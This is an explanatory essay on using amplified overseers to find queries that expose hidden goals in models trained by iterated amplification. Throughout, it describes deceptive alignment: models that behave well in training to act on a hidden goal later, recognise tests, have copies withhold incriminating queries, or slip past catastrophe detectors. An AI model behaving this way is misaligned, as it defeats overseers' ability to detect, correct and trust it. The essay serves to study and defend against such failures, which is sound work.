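# Searching for queries that expose hidden goals in models trained by iterated amplification

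## How a hidden goal can survive imitation training

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training an AI system on tasks that no person can demonstrate or reliably judge, such as setting economic policy or designing a city's transit system. A person works on a task with help from several copies of an AI model, and the model is then trained to reproduce the group's answers on its own. Copies of the improved model become the assistants for the next round, and the process repeats. Paul Christiano developed the idea and, with Shlegeris and Amodei, tested it on a set of small problems in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018).

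Imitation training constrains a model's answers but not how the model arrives at them. A model could therefore answer every training question correctly while having a goal that its developers never intended. Training would not correct this goal, and the model might act on it later when given a kind of question that training had not included. Christiano and others have proposed using the stronger system, a person assisted by copies of the model, to search for questions on which the model would reveal such a goal. The developers would then train the model on the questions found.

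### One round of amplification

Amplification is the step that builds the stronger question-answerer. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a person answers a question with access to a model M. In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, the person reads a question, asks copies of M a fixed number of helpful subquestions, one at a time, and then gives a final answer. In their example of a realistic task, a person comparing two transit designs might have one copy compare how useful the designs are, another compare their costs, and a third look for risks, and then weigh the replies. The group needs only a small advantage over a single copy. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, M can still learn from them.

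The other half of the round is distillation, which trains one fast model to imitate the slow group. Training adjusts M's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until M gives, in a single step, the answers that Amp(M) gave to the same questions. As M improves, so does Amp(M), and its better answers become the new target. At first M answers at random and the person does all the work, but later the person mostly coordinates. Since nobody can work through millions of questions, Christiano and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the person's decisions, and used its predictions in place of the person's decisions when generating training answers.

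One of their test problems illustrates the mechanism. The task is to find where item *x* ends up after someone applies the same reshuffling of 64 items *k* times. Suppose M can already answer for *k* up to 4. To answer for *k* = 8, the person asks a copy of M where *x* is after four applications, gets the answer *y*, and asks another copy where *y* is after four more. M then learns to answer for *k* = 8 directly, so in the next round the person can use copies of M to answer for *k* = 16.

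On five tasks of this sort, the method learned almost as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to break up a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. These results are encouraging but narrow, because a hand-written program stood in for the person and the tasks came with a known way of splitting them. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments give no evidence on whether people can split up messy real problems.

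The decomposition is used only to produce the answers and is then discarded, so M never has to work through the subquestions. Christiano and colleagues expect that M's internal procedure will generally differ from the person's. They count this as a benefit because many problems are quicker to solve whole than in pieces. But it also means M could learn a procedure that nobody intended.

The choice of training questions can also let a hidden goal survive. The designers have to train M on a distribution broad enough to cover both the questions they care about and their subquestions, but no real training run covers all possible inputs. Hubinger notes that M would have to learn to predict perfectly on all of them to reach the process's theoretical limit, a vast tree of people consulting one another.

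### Learned optimizers and deceptive alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) provides terms for what might go wrong inside M. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimizer, since it searches through possible parameters. The model it finds may also be one, in which case it is a learned optimizer (a "mesa-optimizer" in the paper). Nobody writes down a learned optimizer's objective, and training keeps whichever one led to good performance. For example, if an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, the objective "reach something red" earns the same score as "reach a door", and only a maze with blue doors would distinguish the two. An agent that seeks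 red things has a hidden goal, meaning an objective that differs from the intended one but does not change its outputs in training.

The red-seeking agent deceives nobody, but a model with a hidden goal may also behave well in training in order to act on the goal later. This is called deceptive alignment, and Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with a robot on a small grid. The training objective is to reach corner A, the robot's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible, and there are two training episodes followed by three in deployment. If the robot goes to B in its first training episode, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once in total. If it goes to A in both training episodes, its objective survives and it reaches B three times. To follow this strategy, a model must have an objective that extends past the next parameter update, represent the fact that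 training selects for something, and expect that selection to end.

Researchers disagree about how likely training is to produce such a model. Hubinger and colleagues describe their own analysis of which outcome training favours as speculative. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that an advanced system which learned to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction, including the argument from deceptive alignment, and conclude that they fail. In amplification, however, M soon starts to imitate a human who relies on copies of M, so extending their conclusion to amplification requires the further premise that the copies add nothing to the answers that a human would not have put there. The calculation that follows concerns what happens to a hidden goal if one is present, however unlikely that may be.

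### Why matching answers produce no correction

Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. For imitation, as in *Synthesizing amplification and debate*, the loss is the difference between M's answer and the amplified overseer's answer on questions from the training distribution. (The amplified overseer is Amp(M) in its role as the source of answers for M.) Written as an average over queries *q*:

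L(M) = Σ_q w(q) · d(q)

w(q) is the share of training that goes to query *q*, and d(q) is the mismatch between the two answers. When the overseer gives one definite answer, a common choice for d(q) is −ln p, where *p* is the probability that M assigns to that answer. The mismatch is 0 at *p* = 1, about 0.7 at *p* = 0.5, and 4.6 at *p* = 0.01. Because the mismatch is never negative, L reaches its minimum of zero when M gives the overseer's answer with certainty on every query with nonzero weight.

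The gradient is the list of slopes of L, one for each parameter, and training moves each parameter in the direction in which L falls. A typical model computes a score s(a, q) for every possible answer *a* and converts the scores into probabilities. With the mismatch defined as above, the slope for a parameter θ works out as

∂L/∂θ = Σ_q w(q) · Σ_a [M(a|q) − Amp(M)(a|q)] · ∂s(a, q)/∂θ

The bracket is the probability that M gives answer *a* minus the probability that the overseer gives it. Amp(M) contains M, but this adds no further term because training treats the overseer's answers as fixed targets. If these probabilities match on every training query, every bracket is zero, so the slope is zero for every parameter, including those that encode the model's goal. When the overseer's answers vary from one occasion to the next, the minimum of L is above zero, but the brackets are still zero once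 M reproduces the overseer's probabilities.

Nothing in the formula refers to a goal. If two models give identical answers on the training queries, one because it has the intended goal and the other because good answers now serve a different goal later, they have the same loss. Once they match the overseer, they both have a gradient of zero. Hubinger and colleagues reach this conclusion without using a formula. They argue that under what they call pure deception, the objective affects the outputs so little that there is little pressure to change it, and it "crystallizes". *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls the extreme version of this claim the "crystallization hypothesis", in which a model's goals basically stop changing once it is deliberately optimizing for what training rewards, and distinguishes it from a looser version.

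Real training doesn't make M match the amplified system perfectly. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the model's accuracy always stayed below that of the amplified system, which leaves some gradient. The effect on a hidden goal depends on the source of the remaining mismatch. If M can't yet do what the amplified system can, the gradient should mostly improve its skill, and a model with a hidden goal can become more skilled like any other. If M sometimes acts on its hidden goal during training, Hubinger and colleagues expect some pressure on the objective. They think this stage is unstable, and that a more competent model will end up either robustly aligned or purely deceptive.

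### Adding one query

A search can make a difference through the weights w(q). The numbers in the following example are invented. M matches the overseer on every training query, but its hidden goal has a trigger, a feature of the input that makes M act on the goal. Here the trigger is a statement that training has ended. One query contains this statement and asks for a review of a transit design. The overseer would give a sound review. M gives that review a probability of 0.01 and puts nearly all the remaining probability on an answer that serves its own goal.

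As long as this query has no weight in training, it contributes 0 × 4.6 = 0 to the loss. Its contribution would still be zero if M misbehaved more flagrantly, for example by giving the sound review a probability of one in a million, which would raise the mismatch to 13.8. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* makes the general point that a loss that rewards good behaviour secures it only on average, and only while deployment queries come from the same distribution as training queries.

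Now suppose an adversary, meaning any person, model or procedure that searches for failures, finds the query, and the developers give it a weight of 0.001. The loss rises by 0.001 × 4.6 = 0.0046. The slope of the loss with respect to the sound review's score is 0.001 × (0.01 − 1), or about −0.001, so training raises that score. The other queries still contribute nothing, so at this point the whole gradient comes from the new one.

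Ordinary training may never include the query. If queries like it made up one in a billion of those that arise naturally, a run of ten million queries would have about a 1% chance of including even one. If the adversary finds the query and the developers give it a weight of 0.001, it becomes a million times more frequent. Such additions fit naturally into amplification. In *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA*, each round starts with a question from either the training distribution or an adversary, although the adversary's main job there is to make good use of scarce human answers. If nobody can write down the triggering query, a description of it (a "pseudo-input") may have to take its place.

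The example assumes that the overseer's answer to the new query is good. But copies of M help produce that answer, and they have the same hidden goal. If the person gives these copies the statement about the end of training, they may also act on the goal, and M would then learn from a bad target.

Even with a good target, the correction acts on M's behaviour at that query and may not change its goal. Training could replace the goal with the intended one. It could also leave the goal alone and change what M takes as evidence that training is over, so that this statement no longer works as a trigger but another still does. Hubinger and colleagues raise the possibility that an update made after a model has acted on its goal could improve its planning until it stops making detectable mistakes. The loss on the added query falls towards zero in each of these cases, so developers cannot tell from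 a low loss which one has happened.

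## Deciding which behaviour counts as a failure

An adversary that searches for failures needs a rule for recognising them. The developers are looking for the rare query on which M does something they could not tolerate even once. The mismatch between M's answer and the overseer's is a poor rule for finding such queries. M lags behind the overseer in general, so an adversary looking for the largest mismatch would mostly return hard questions that M lacks the skill to answer well.

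Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, distinguish settings where a single action can be catastrophic from those where none can. Good performance on average is enough in the less dangerous settings, but developers also have to avoid the worst failures when one action could be catastrophic.

### Learning with catastrophes

*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to accept even one occurrence. One example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

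In Christiano's model of the problem, an agent acts in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript, which records what the agent observed and did. For M, an episode could be a single query and its answer. During training, the developers can ask an oracle whether a transcript is catastrophic. They can ask about any sequence of observations and actions, even one that has never occurred, so they can start training against catastrophes before the agent has done anything. Once the agent is acting in the world, nobody has time to consult the oracle about each action, and one catastrophic transcript counts as immediate failure. He therefore scores a learning method by the probability of a catastrophe and by the total reward if there is none.

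Researchers usually compare a learner with the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) in some class. Christiano compares it with the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision. Suppose one policy earns an average reward of 0.90 but causes a catastrophe on one observation in a billion, and another earns 0.85 and never causes one. The learner then has to match 0.85. This comparison requires a safe policy to exist, so Christiano assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does.

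The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment that this assumption is fairly strong. No policy could satisfy an oracle that looked only at outcomes, because for any outcome it condemned, some conceivable environment would produce that outcome whatever the agent did. Christiano's oracle also looks at the agent's decision. It should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that the developers have a right to expect the agent to handle them. Suppose a query contains forged test results so convincing that any competent engineer would approve the bridge. If M approves it and the bridge falls, M has not failed by this standard. Shah replied that the framework then covers only foreseeable catastrophes, and that the requirement that the oracle can identify them should be stated explicitly.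 The narrower framework still covers hidden goals, since a model acting on one generally does harm that it could foresee.

With unlimited access to the oracle, the learning is straightforward. Before each episode, the developers run the agent in every possible environment. If any transcript is catastrophic, they add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. If the learner is competent, this loop ends, because the number of added transcripts is at most the time needed to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy plus the number of episodes. Since nobody can run the agent in every possible environment, Christiano substitutes an adversary that plays the part of the environment. It receives a reward of +1 when the transcript is catastrophic and −1 when it is not. After the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row, the agent moves on to a real episode. The developers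 have to hope that the world cannot produce a catastrophe that the adversary could not. Christiano doubts that this is enough without other techniques.

In one version of the model, all the training comes first, and catastrophes during training carry no penalty. *Online Learning 2*, a formal follow-up, notes that this no longer holds if the AI system can escape from its training simulation.

The oracle could be a person while the system is weak. A powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a person, so Christiano wants the oracle to be a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the system being trained. The amplified overseer is an obvious candidate. Competence alone may not be enough, because the oracle also has to know enough about how the system arrived at its action. Christiano calls this the informed oversight problem.

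### Malign and benign failures

Christiano later divided failures into two kinds. In a benign failure, the system performs badly in a situation it cannot handle. Its behaviour may be erratic, or it may serve an outside attacker. In a malign failure, the system remains competent but works towards an unintended goal. Suppose M reviews a transit design with an unfamiliar signalling system and does not report a flaw. The failure is benign if M missed the flaw because it had never encountered such a system, and malign if M noticed the flaw but left it out because an accident would serve its own goal, though the review could be word for word the same in both cases.

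He thinks eliminating benign failures in the worst case is neither necessary nor possible. He compares them to security vulnerabilities, which create openings for harm but do not consistently work against human values. He grants that, like human incompetence, they could still be disastrous when the stakes are high. Malign failures consistently favour the system's goals over people's, and he regards them as an existential risk even without any other dangerous technology.

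Christiano is more hopeful about preventing malign failures, partly because he thinks they are less likely and partly because of how a model becomes competent. Gradient descent makes a part of the network intelligent only by exercising it, so a malign failure has to rely on machinery that also ran during training, when M behaved well. Investigators might find that machinery by studying M on ordinary training queries. A benign failure can come from a simple gap in what M has learned, which leaves much less to find. Christiano also thinks that an overseer much smarter than M could realistically recognise a malign answer.

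Some cases don't fit the division clearly. A system might predict what a person wants and then search for the strategy that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the system is incompetent in one sense, but it then competently pursues the wrong goal. Christiano hopes that aiming for corrigible behaviour, meaning behaviour that does not resist correction, would make the division clearer than aiming for optimal behaviour, though he calls this hope highly speculative.

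### What an acceptable answer has to be

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* takes two conditions from Christiano for defining acceptable behaviour. The definition has to be strict enough that developers would be happy with a model that always met it and also earned a high reward on average. It also has to be lenient enough that always meeting it would not make a hard problem much harder. "Never give a wrong answer" is too strict, because no model could comply. "Never recommend a nuclear strike" is easy to follow, but a model could follow it while sabotaging a power grid. Hubinger counts honest mistakes and answers that do nothing interesting as acceptable. A model that refused every query would therefore pass, and developers would have to rely on the average reward to rule it out.

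A model with a hidden goal could do harm through answers that look like honest mistakes. A judge who excuses honest mistakes and sees only the transit review would have to excuse the dishonest version too. To tell the two versions apart, the judge needs evidence about why M gave the answer.

Hubinger suggests that developers might want the definition to include corrigibility, non-deception and myopia. M would violate corrigibility if it steered its developers away from retraining it so that it could keep its goal. It would violate non-deception if it tried to make them believe something it represents internally as false. A myopic model cares only about its present answer, so it would have no reason to behave well now for the sake of a later opportunity. All three standards concern M's motives or beliefs, which a single answer may not reveal.

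Shah asked whether developers need to target catastrophes, since even a weak corrigible system would know to avoid them. Another commenter answered that a system could look corrigible on the training distribution and then turn malign after deployment, so developers may need to train against catastrophes to get a corrigible system. Shah accepted this. On that view, corrigibility is one of the standards developers would apply in the search, and it does not make the search unnecessary.

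Some formal results support choosing a narrow standard. *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* summarises two papers for AAAI 2026, an AI conference. One proves that aligning a system to "all human values" is intractable even in best-case scenarios. The other shows that corrigibility is among a narrow set of objectives to which the main form of this result does not apply, and it bounds the probability that corrigibility fails when the system learns or plans imperfectly. These results make corrigibility a more promising target, but developers would still need a way to check whether a particular trained network is corrigible.

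Training a model to meet any standard can also make that standard less reliable. A commenter on *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* worried that the model might learn only to appear acceptable, which would make its bad behaviour harder to detect. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the standard has to work only until the model becomes deceptive. Before then, he argued, the danger is ordinary overfitting, which he considers solvable, perhaps with an easily checked standard such as myopia. This helps if the checks begin early enough, but it offers little reassurance about models that are already deceptive, which the search for hidden goals is supposed to expose.

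### A weaker model as the judge

In 2024 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, outlined a more concrete judge in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. ARC calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. Destroying all life on Earth would qualify, while a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian would be undesirable but not catastrophic. The judge is a catastrophe detector, a procedure that checks whether an action would be catastrophic. ARC assumes that it is practical for developers to use the detector in training but not to check every output after deployment. Even if they could check every output, blocking one might itself be catastrophic in an emergency with no safe alternative.

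The detector needs a reasonable chance of catching every kind of catastrophe, and there has to be a useful model that almost never sets it off. ARC does not know how to build one with both properties. Its default plan is to have a weaker model that the developers trust examine the actions of the stronger model M. The weaker model would get several advantages to make up for its lack of ability:

- It has more time to think than M had, so it can examine each part of an action in detail.
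- It can question M about what each part is for and look for inconsistencies in the replies.
- It can run separate experiments to test M's claims and look for side effects.
- It can be conservative and flag any part that it does not understand.

ARC's plan departs from Christiano's earlier requirement that the judge be more competent than the system in training. A weaker judge may be easier to trust but may miss more failures. The amplified overseer should meet Christiano's requirement, but the copies of M inside it may not be trustworthy.

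If M is much smarter than the weaker model, it may find catastrophic actions that the weaker model does not recognise as catastrophic. ARC thinks that developers could tolerate a low chance of the weaker model recognising such actions, since a deceptive model would still set off the detector more often than a benign one. The problem is more serious if M knows that the weaker model has no chance of recognising a particular action, because a deceptive M could then take that action and look benign.

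The detector can also flag harmless actions. Slightly altered pictures can often make image classifiers give arbitrary wrong labels, and ARC expects that some harmless actions might fool the weaker model in a similar way. If benign models produce such actions more often than a deceptive model slips up in training, the detector cannot tell benign models from deceptive ones.

### When false alarms outnumber slips

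An example with invented numbers shows how demanding this is. Suppose a model with a hidden goal almost always recognises when it is under test, but it misjudges one query in a billion and acts catastrophically. A benign model never does. (ARC argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a system to stumble into by accident.) If *s* is the rate of slips, *c* the chance that the detector catches a slip, and *f* the rate at which it wrongly flags harmless outputs, then

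flag rate of the benign model = *f*

flag rate of the hidden-goal model = *s* · *c* + (1 − *s*) · *f* ≈ *f* + *s* · *c*

The hidden goal shows only in the extra term *s* · *c*, which must be large enough relative to *f* to be noticeable. The table gives the expected number of flags per billion outputs.

| Detector | Benign model | Hidden-goal model |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every slip, wrongly flags one harmless output in a million | 1,000 | 1,001 |
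| Catches every slip, wrongly flags one in a trillion | 0.001 | 1.001 |
| Catches one slip in a hundred, wrongly flags one in a trillion | 0.001 | 0.011 |

The detector in the top row never misses a catastrophe, but its flag rates for the two models differ by only 0.1%. Over a trillion outputs, it would flag about 1,000,000 from the benign model and 1,001,000 from the hidden-goal model, and chance alone moves such counts by about 1,000. Two benign models could easily differ by more than that because of their writing style. The detector in the bottom row misses 99 slips in 100, but its flag rate is 11 times higher for the hidden-goal model. Measuring rates this small is a separate problem.

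The example also shows the drawback of a conservative detector. If the weaker model flags everything it does not understand, it misses fewer catastrophes but raises more false alarms. Developers could train M to propose only actions that the weaker model can follow, but this might make M less useful. They could also examine the flagged outputs more closely. With 1,001 flags and one real slip, however, this second review would have to misjudge far fewer than one harmless case in a thousand, and some of those cases were flagged because they look dangerous.

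ARC hoped to make detectors more robust with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would use M's internal workings to tell whether an action looks benign because it is benign or because M chose it to look that way. ARC gave this work low priority because it thought estimating the probability of a catastrophe was more likely to prove impossible than specifying what counts as one. In the more recent *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writing in a personal capacity reports that work on anomaly detection is mostly on hold and that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC's wider plan also needs a function, however slow, that scores outputs by how good they are. The same researcher thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is choosing what to align a model to.

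## Asking the amplified overseer for concrete queries

A judge can only assess outputs that someone gives it, and the worst outputs are too rare for the developers to wait for. They need a source of queries on which M might fail. In amplification the natural source is Amp(M), the person working with copies of the current model. One round of the search would go like this:

1. The developers ask Amp(M) for a query on which M is likely to behave unacceptably.
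2. They run M on that query.
3. Amp(M) judges M's output by the developers' standard and writes its own answer to the query.
4. The developers add the query and the overseer's answer to the distillation data, with far more weight than such a query would have in ordinary use.
5. They train M on the enlarged data, build a new Amp(M) from the result, and start again.

Most of the difficulty lies in the first step, which the person can handle like any other hard question, by splitting it up. To find a query about transit designs on which M would act on a hidden goal, the person might ask one copy of M what a system like M would accept as evidence that its training had ended. A second copy could list the decisions in a transit project that someone with other aims would most like to influence. A third could use both answers to write a realistic request for a review, and the person would check the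 draft before anyone ran M on it.

One run of M may be too few. If M acts on its hidden goal in only 1% of runs on this query, it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If M's answer already matches the overseer's, adding the pair to the data changes almost nothing. Such queries are still worth recording, since the overseer can learn from its failed guesses.

### Why a smarter overseer makes the search more promising

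Christiano thinks methods for preventing rare failures are much more likely to work if the overseer is significantly smarter than the model being trained, and he hopes amplification can provide such an overseer. He suspects AI safety researchers have been so pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined the overseer having to check models much smarter than itself.

The overseer's advantage over M helps it write queries as well as judge answers. If M can tell a test from a real request, it will behave well on the test and the search will find nothing. But M has to tell them apart in a single step, while the overseer can use many calls to copies of M to forge one document.

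Oversight looks much less likely to succeed if the overseer falls behind M. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models oversight that proceeds through several levels. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeds less than 52% of the time when the system being overseen is 400 Elo points stronger than the baseline overseer, and even less often against stronger systems. (Elo is a rating scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%.) In amplification, the copies of M should keep the overseer ahead of M. But the overseer needs to be ahead specifically at predicting and provoking M's misbehaviour, and a group that reviews transit designs better than M does may not be much better at fooling it.

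The copies of M also have a conflict of interest because they are helping to search for their own misbehaviour. If M has a hidden goal and recognises the purpose of the subquestions, its copies have a reason to suggest harmless queries. The developers can confirm any failure the overseer finds by running M again, but if it finds none, they cannot tell whether M is safe or its copies withheld queries that would expose it.

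Starting the search from the first round of amplification might help. Christiano makes a similar argument about verification, which means proving that a system never misbehaves. If developers trust the model from the first step, they can trust an overseer built from it, use that overseer to verify the next model, and so on. He suggests that the first step may be easier to secure because developers could limit it to a small range of questions, use a weaker model, or replace the human with a simple, explicit core of reasoning. In the search, developers could likewise build the overseer from the previous round's model, which has already passed its own search. However, this would shrink the overseer's lead over the new M to whatever M failed to learn when it was trained to imitate that overseer.

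### Who searches, and what they can see

Developers could instead train a separate model as the adversary, rewarding it whenever M fails on a query it wrote. After training, it could write millions of queries with little compute, whereas each proposal from the overseer takes many calls to M and perhaps some of a person's time. It also need not contain copies of M, so it would not automatically inherit M's hidden goal. But if M fails on only one query in a billion, a new adversary earns no rewards to learn from, while the overseer can reason about possible triggers without having seen a failure. Developers could combine the two by first training the adversary to imitate the overseer's proposals and then improving it through rewards. Christiano lists amplification as a way to make an adversary more powerful without changing its task.

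The developers must also decide whether the adversary sees only M's outputs or can examine its internals too. With outputs alone, the adversary can't detect a near miss, because M's answer looks the same whether or not M came close to concluding that training was over. Christiano illustrates this with aliens who use human evolution to produce mathematicians. If the aliens only tested behaviour, they might conclude that humans faithfully solve any problem, especially after generations of selection had removed those who refused. If they looked inside the humans' heads, they might discover that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

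He admits the example is exotic but expects the same pattern in messier practical cases. He believes malign failures rely on machinery that also runs in training, so he thinks a model that would fail malignantly under some condition must in some sense already be testing for it.

Looking inside M becomes risky when developers train on everything they see there. After many rounds, they may have removed the failures they can understand and left the ones they can't. Christiano would use transparency this way only if he had great faith in the methods. He advises developers who are at all unsure to treat even one potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project before continuing.

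### Making the adversary's task easier

Christiano's list of aids also includes transparency tools (methods for reading what a model represents or computes from its internals), which could point the adversary towards likely failures. They could also broaden the definition of success to include getting M to think in a way that looks likely to cause a catastrophe in other circumstances. In the transit example, the adversary might succeed by getting M to consider whether it could now safely act on its own goal, even if M decided not to.

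Developers could also make M's inputs easier for the adversary to fake. If M reads the day's news in full, the adversary has to invent a whole consistent day of events, but if M reads only a three-line summary, the adversary has to write only three lines. M would then lose information that it might need. Developers could also let the adversary alter some of M's internal computation directly, but they would have to limit these changes, because an adversary with too much control could make any model fail.

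The last aid comes from verification. Christiano treats finding attacks and proving that none exist as one problem. The adversary looks for one input that M handles badly, while a proof has to show that M handles every possible input well. A proof that lists every input is exponentially long. One that covers many inputs at once can be much shorter, but it then has to rule out some attacks that no real input could carry out.

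Suppose part of a network takes a number *x* between 0 and 1, computes *a* = *x* and *b* = 1 − *x*, and adds them. The sum is always 1, and the developers want to prove that it never exceeds 1.5. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes a technique called interval bound propagation, which tracks only the range of each number. Both *a* and *b* range from 0 to 1, so the technique gives a range of 0 to 2 for the sum. An adversary who may choose any values within these ranges can pick *a* = *b* = 1 and exceed the limit, although no *x* produces that combination. If the developers train the network until even this adversary fails, no real input can exceed the limit either.

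Kohli and colleagues used such bounds to train image classifiers that provably resist small changes to an image. Unacceptable behaviour in a transit review is much harder to specify that precisely, and one reader of Christiano's proposals thought this problem alone seemed enough to rule out verification. Christiano suggests adapting an existing catastrophe checker, such as the overseer, to judge the wider set of attacks as well.

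### Learning from weaker versions of the model

An adversary can usually propose far more queries than it is practical to run. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) developed a way to select the most promising ones and tested it on two simulated agents, a racing car that failed if it hit a wall and a humanoid that failed if it fell over. The adversary could choose only the starting conditions, meaning the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial pose.

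The median trained humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes, after somewhat under 300,000 episodes of training. That is far too few failures for a network to learn which poses are dangerous. But earlier versions of the humanoid had fallen much more often, and those falls were recorded during training. Uesato and colleagues trained a small network on such records to predict the chance of failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. To search for a failure, they drew a batch of starting conditions at random (1,000 for the car and 10,000 for the humanoid), ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

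The table gives medians over five agents of each kind, so the rows do not divide exactly.

| | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Saving in episodes | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Time to find a failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to find a failure, with the predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
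| Saving in time, counting the predictor's training | 27-fold | 61-fold |

The search only needs the predictor to rank the starting conditions correctly, so it selects the same ones even if the predictor rates every risk a hundred times too high.

Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning every starting condition that had caused a failure during training. This was often much better than random testing, but for one humanoid it found no failures. The agent had learned to handle those poses and could still fall in other situations. Developers who retrain M on the queries they find could run into the same problem, so finding no failures on those queries should not reassure them much. Rerunning old queries is still useful, because reliability did not improve steadily over training and some later versions of the humanoid fell more often than earlier ones.

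For M, the weaker versions would be models from earlier in training or from earlier rounds. The method assumes that their failures are related to the current model's, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it is insufficient when the failures look nothing alike. The assumption is doubtful for hidden goals, because early versions of M would mostly fail through lack of skill, and a predictor trained on those failures would steer the search towards hard questions. The failure records would be more useful if M had passed through the unstable stage that Hubinger and colleagues expect, in which a model sometimes acts on its own objective during training. If M had concealed its goal from the start, the records would contain no examples of this behaviour for the predictor to learn from.

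The adversary in these experiments was also limited to situations that the agent could naturally encounter. If only one natural query in a billion contains M's trigger, only about one in 100,000 random batches of 10,000 queries will include such a query, and even a perfect predictor cannot select a query that is not in the batch. The overseer's proposals could replace the random draws, and the predictor would then select which of them to run.

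### Asking when plausible models disagree

Another way to choose queries is to use disagreement between models. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies a system that imitates a demonstrator and can ask the demonstrator to take over at any step. In amplification, the demonstrator would be the amplified overseer.

The system considers many candidate models of the demonstrator. Each has a weight, which depends on its initial plausibility and on how well it predicted the demonstrator's past actions. The system takes a candidate seriously if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose. The system then takes each action *a* with the lowest probability that any of these top candidates π assigns to it, and it asks the demonstrator with the probability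 left over:

P(take action *a*) = min_π π(a)

P(ask) = 1 − Σ_a min_π π(a)

Suppose two candidates are left and a query has two possible answers. On an ordinary query, one candidate gives the answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The lowest values for the two answers are 0.8 and 0.1, which add up to 0.9, so the system asks the demonstrator for help with the remaining probability of 0.1. Now suppose one candidate describes an honest overseer, while the other has made the same predictions so far but turns harmful when training appears to be over. On a query that contains this trigger, the honest candidate gives 0.99 and 0.01, and the harmful one gives 0.01 and 0.99. Both of the lowest values are 0.01, so the system asks with probability 0.98. Nobody has to think of the trigger in advance, because the system asks for help when the trigger appears in normal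 use, but the demonstrator has to stay available after deployment.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the system asks less and less often. Let θ_t be the probability of asking at step *t*, |A| the number of possible actions, and *w* the initial weight of the true model of the demonstrator. Then

E[Σ_t θ_t³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The right-hand side is finite, so θ_t must shrink towards zero, although the system may never stop asking entirely. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model always stays among the top candidates, so α should be well below *w*. As long as the true model stays among them and the world responds to an action the same way regardless of who chose it, an event that would be extremely unlikely under the demonstrator is also unlikely under the imitator.

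The bound is extremely loose as a guide to how often the imitator will need help. In a toy example, the imitator learned the restaurant preferences of a travel agency's three clients, using about half a million candidates and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps it made about 487 requests for help on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. If all the candidates start with equal weight, the right-hand side of the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

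The proof also requires the true demonstrator to be among the candidates. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is infeasible in many realistic settings, because a computational model will never match a real demonstrator exactly. They have no general advice on estimating *w*, which designers need in order to choose α.

A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post that introduces the paper, used a deliberately hard case to ask how many requests the imitator might have to make. There are 1,000 candidates, only one of them true, and 1,000 decisions. On one decision, all 999 false candidates predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single false candidate disagrees with all the rest. The imitator sees a 999-to-1 split every time and cannot tell beforehand which decision is the dangerous one, so it has to ask about all of them. In cases like this,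 the number of requests grows in proportion to 1/w, and the commenter thought *w* could be astronomically small.

Cohen agreed about the worst case but thought it was a preposterous description of the real world. He argued that a single paragraph of text would eliminate at least half of the false candidates that began with more weight than the true one. As long as each new paragraph does this, the number of requests grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. After that, the number depends on how much weight treacherous candidates have relative to the true one.

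Another participant sketched an algorithm for the simpler case of a demonstrator whose actions involve no randomness. It uses ε, an upper limit on the total weight of malign candidates, and δ, a lower limit on the weight of the true candidate. The system answers by itself when the candidates favouring one answer outweigh those favouring the other by more than ε, because malign candidates alone could not produce that margin. This takes roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ requests for help. The first commenter agreed that this answered the question for that case, but thought that ε/δ could still be impractically large. They also worried that tracking so many candidates would make every answer require more computation, and that asking for help might not be safe if many systems stopped to wait at once.

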